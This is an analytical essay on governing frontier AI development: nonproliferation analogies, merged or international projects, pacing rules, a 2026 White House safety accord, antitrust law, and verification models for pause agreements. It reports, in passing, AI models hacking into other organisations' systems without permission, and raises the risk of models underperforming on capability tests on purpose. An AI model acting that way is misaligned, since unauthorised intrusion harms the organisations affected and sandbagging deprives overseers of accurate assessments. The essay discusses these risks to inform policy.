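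Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa joined after dismantling its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as they gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

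The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that were allowed to keep their weapons. Although few countries had them, the two largest holders still raced each other, and the world's total rose from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

In an AI version of this bargain, a few licensed developers would sell access to their models, and everyone else would agree not to train frontier models. Fewer organisations could then have a serious accident or publish dangerous weights. The licensed developers could still race each other, and they would have more power over everyone else.

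The AI bargain would also be harder to keep. Many countries could do without the bomb because an ally protected them and the bomb earned them nothing, but a country without frontier AI might give up much of its future income. That country would depend on access that the holders of frontier AI could withdraw. A customer with good access can use a model's answers to train a competing model, much as Indian scientists made plutonium for a bomb in a research reactor supplied for peaceful purposes.

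### One Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought analysis, examines how a merger of the Western developers would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. It concludes with confidence only that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power further, and it leaves the size of both effects uncertain.

Even among Western companies, a merger might reduce racing only modestly. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could restrain separate companies by regulating them. A merger would also end any benefits of rivalry, such as giving companies a reason to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

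Pooling the West's computing power could make the race with China more or less dangerous. It might speed up American development, and a longer lead could reduce the danger by giving the United States more time to pause later. Suppose the United States is 24 months from some dangerous level of AI and China is 30 months away, which leaves the United States six months for safety work. If a merger cuts the American time to 20 months, the lead grows to ten months. But if China responds with its own merger and cuts its time to 25 months, the lead shrinks to five months, and both countries reach the dangerous level sooner than they would have without the mergers.

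Forethought adds that a merger might not speed up the United States at all, because a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Using the extra lead for a pause could also be politically difficult, because a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it awkward to stop just short of that goal.

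The analysis finds that a merged project would be harder to steal from, but also a more attractive target. It therefore tentatively opposes a merger because of the power it would concentrate. Besides making a coup easier, a monopoly would probably leave the rest of the world with worse AI, so fewer people would have a say in the future AI brings about. A government could write rules against this, for instance by barring the project from political lobbying, advertising and investing in media companies, but a later government could drop them.

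### Objections to Forethought's verdict

Forethought lists several ways its verdict might be wrong, and one looks more serious now than it did in 2024. Forethought assumes that governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but the US government has not done so, and the leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause. If the realistic alternative to a merger is several lightly regulated companies, a merger looks better. Models of racing also support a merger when they predict a large gain from having fewer rivals.

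The best reply to this objection is that how well either arrangement works probably depends on the same government. A government that can't write sensible rules for five companies is unlikely to run a single project well, and its mistakes would be harder to escape if that project were the only one.

China might also lack the chips to speed up in response, in which case an American merger would lengthen the American lead and give the United States time to be careful. This is plausible because American developers spend far more on computing power than Chinese developers do, though a Chinese government that felt threatened could also pool its companies' resources.

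Others argue that a merger is inevitable, so people should work on making it a good one. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one project, the leader's AI to improve itself until nobody can catch up, or the government to take over for national security. Forethought answers that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second project can still make a profit. Governments also routinely buy weapons from private contractors without merging them.

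To stop one developer from pulling far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, its rivals would never be much more than a year behind. If AI-driven research cut that to a month, the gap would shrink to about a month. But each buyer would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and a careful leader would have less time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

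A merger could also cover only part of the work. In one of Forethought's examples, a central project would do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share its near-best models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A dangerous new system could first appear in only one place, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But all the suppliers' products would use the same base model, so a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty in it could end up in all of them.

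In Forethought's other example, the companies stay separate but need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. This seems the better starting point, because it keeps independent experts and different training methods while limiting how fast the most reckless company can go. It would fail if the companies captured the regulator, or if a president used that power to reward companies that did him favours.

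### An international project

Supporters of an international project usually point to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or to Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote, richer countries pay more, and the founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. These rules suit particle physics because nobody gains much by discovering a particle first. Publishing everything would be a poor rule for a laboratory that made dangerous AI models. CERN also never stopped its members from running national laboratories, so an AI laboratory on the same terms would be one more developer.

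Intelsat, founded in 1964, is closer to a commercial AI project. Members owned shares roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites. The American company Comsat began with about 61% and managed the system. Other countries accepted this because they wanted the service and the United States had the rockets. They later negotiated a limit on any one member's voting power. The example suggests that a country with a large lead may agree to share a project it can still dominate, and that its partners can reduce its control over time. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

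Some proposals would give the joint project a monopoly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Of the arrangements considered here, this would do the most to end racing between states. Member countries would also have less reason to attack it than countries shut out, and anyone trying to seize power through it would have to get past officials from several governments.

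The consortium would still need a host country, which could seize it by force. Staff from many countries could take its secrets home, so a member country might use the project to prepare a covert programme of its own. A consortium made up only of American allies would avoid some of these problems, but China would probably see it much as it would see a national project.

### Pacing several developers

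Several developers could instead stay independent under a common rule that limits how fast they all develop AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier development to slow down. The AI Futures Project has described a way to do this in which outside assessors estimate the risk of each company's next model and the government sets a maximum. In its worked example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the group's own judgments.

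A common rule removes the main reason for racing. It also concentrates power less than a merger would, because several companies remain. Its great weakness is that it binds only companies within reach of the government that made it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign rival to his earlier model of racing labs, using the same illustrative numbers. The rival starts six months behind and develops at full speed. A country that followed the ideal common rule from the earlier model would lose its lead after about 14 months.

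The design of the rule matters greatly. If both countries race, the combined chance of catastrophe is 80%. A rule that gives 5% of the leader's computing power to capability research and 25% to safety for the whole period lowers it to 41%. Gan also tests a ceiling on the monthly risk, and a rule that developers may use only models some months old to help with their research. Ignoring the rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. With the rival racing, they raise the combined risk to 97% and 87%, respectively. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to build systems that are just as capable but less safe.

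These results depend on Gan's main assumption that the danger ends once either country safely finishes developing its most advanced AI. If the second country must still get through its own dangerous period after that, even an agreed pause achieves much less. When both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is then 79% instead of 7%.

A pacing rule also needs something to measure, and computing power is the easiest choice. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December 2026, that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though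 he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore miss models it was meant to cover. A limit based on what models can do would track danger more closely, but developers would have to agree on the tests, and a model might do badly on them on purpose.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing to a common rule in the United States. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

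The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
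3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They agreed to the rule against hacking in response to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed one incident.

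None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that someone he appoints and a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

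The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted in November that it does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit what the firm examines and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but accountants and their clients have tested the same weakness many times.

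The internal layers depend on managers heeding warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have helped, but such committees are not always independent of the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can choose the board that appoints the committee.

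The accord could still reduce accidents if the audits are thorough, and it gives Congress a text to start from. It does little about racing, because a company that spends an extra month on safety still falls a month behind its competitors. It also leaves out every Chinese developer, and even Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. Weak audits could do harm by reassuring customers and legislators who would otherwise have asked for more.

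### Antitrust law

The companies could go further than the accord and agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could well do so. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back devices that would reduce pollution. They settled without admitting guilt. The case shows why the law restricts such pacts. Companies that agree not to compete may also delay safety improvements.

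Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. Encouragement from officials is not enough either. In 1940 oil companies argued that the government had known about and supported their scheme to raise prices, but the court ruled against them because they had not obtained the formal approval the law required. A president's signature on an accord would therefore give companies little protection if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

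US antitrust law gives AI companies more freedom to share test methods, warn one another about security flaws or develop technical standards than to agree on a speed limit, as long as they don't use the contact to divide up the market. The legally safest way to limit speed is a law that binds all of them, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Congress could also exempt a specific agreement, and the Defense Production Act already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements for national defence and shield them from antitrust claims. Any exemption should be narrow and temporary, because five companies allowed to coordinate could also keep prices high and newcomers out. That would bring back much of the concentration of power that having five companies was supposed to prevent.

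### What inspectors can count

Every international version of these arrangements depends on someone being able to check compliance. Nuclear inspectors have had physical things to count. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras to find out whether that much has gone missing. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty. These methods work well at declared sites, but Iraq evaded them before 1991 by building secret ones, and the IAEA then asked its members for wider access.

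Advanced chips are the most promising thing to count in AI, because only a few factories make them and large numbers need buildings, power and cooling that are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements built around a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which someone could break the rules. Inspectors would have to check all computing power above that level, and the agreement would have to specify which chips counted. The analysis covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether enough consumer chips could be used for a violation. It considers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let foreigners into their data centres.

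Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare all their computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors audit, because counting chips does not reveal how they are used. They would also make their research transparent. They would agree to this in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

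Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check an agreement can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who learns where the chips are and how they are connected also learns which targets to bomb. Inspections make an agreed pause safer, but they could make a preventive attack easier if the agreement broke down.

### How long an agreement can last

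A country that has paused needs enough time to detect a rival's cheating and respond before the rival overtakes it. Gan calculates that, in his main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader's advances, so the follower slows down as there is less left to copy.

During the pause, both countries keep buying chips. Computing power doubles every six months, which in the model doubles the speed of research every year. A country that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' AI models has not changed. If the follower started cheating after two years, it would need less than six months to catch up.

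To see what this does to an agreement, suppose that each country values a shared pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0, and that a country whose cheating goes unnoticed gets 3.2. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing too. If q is the chance that the cheating goes unnoticed, honesty pays as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × q

so q must be no more than 68%. If inspectors would find the cheating at a steady rate m per month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, then q is e^(−m × w), and the condition becomes

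m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Halving the available time doubles the amount of monitoring needed. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will agree to a pause if monitoring lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months until the follower catches up | Detection rate needed (per month) | Cost to each country |
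|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay it. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. A leader that needed two months to restart its own programme could rely on the agreement for only about 11 months.

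Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The amount of monitoring in the model is only enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, and most governments would probably want that chance to be lower. In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a serious defeat, even though in the main example the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less to gain by cheating.

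An agreement is harder to sustain between near equals. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't depend on copying. No agreement is then possible at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost, one could begin but would end within a year. Two countries of similar strength are less able to dominate each other, but each has less time to react if the other cheats.

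Countries could make an agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research and letting inspectors check it. In Gan's example, this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months. That is still far short of the five years in Plan A.

They could also limit the chips themselves. The 2015 nuclear deal similarly limited Iran's centrifuges as well as its stock of enriched uranium, which lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran installed more and better centrifuges, and the time fell to a few weeks or less. In Gan's model, freezing both countries' computing power would stop the response time from shrinking. But it would also hold back every other use of AI, so governments and companies would have to give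 up much more than if they paused only the training of more capable models.
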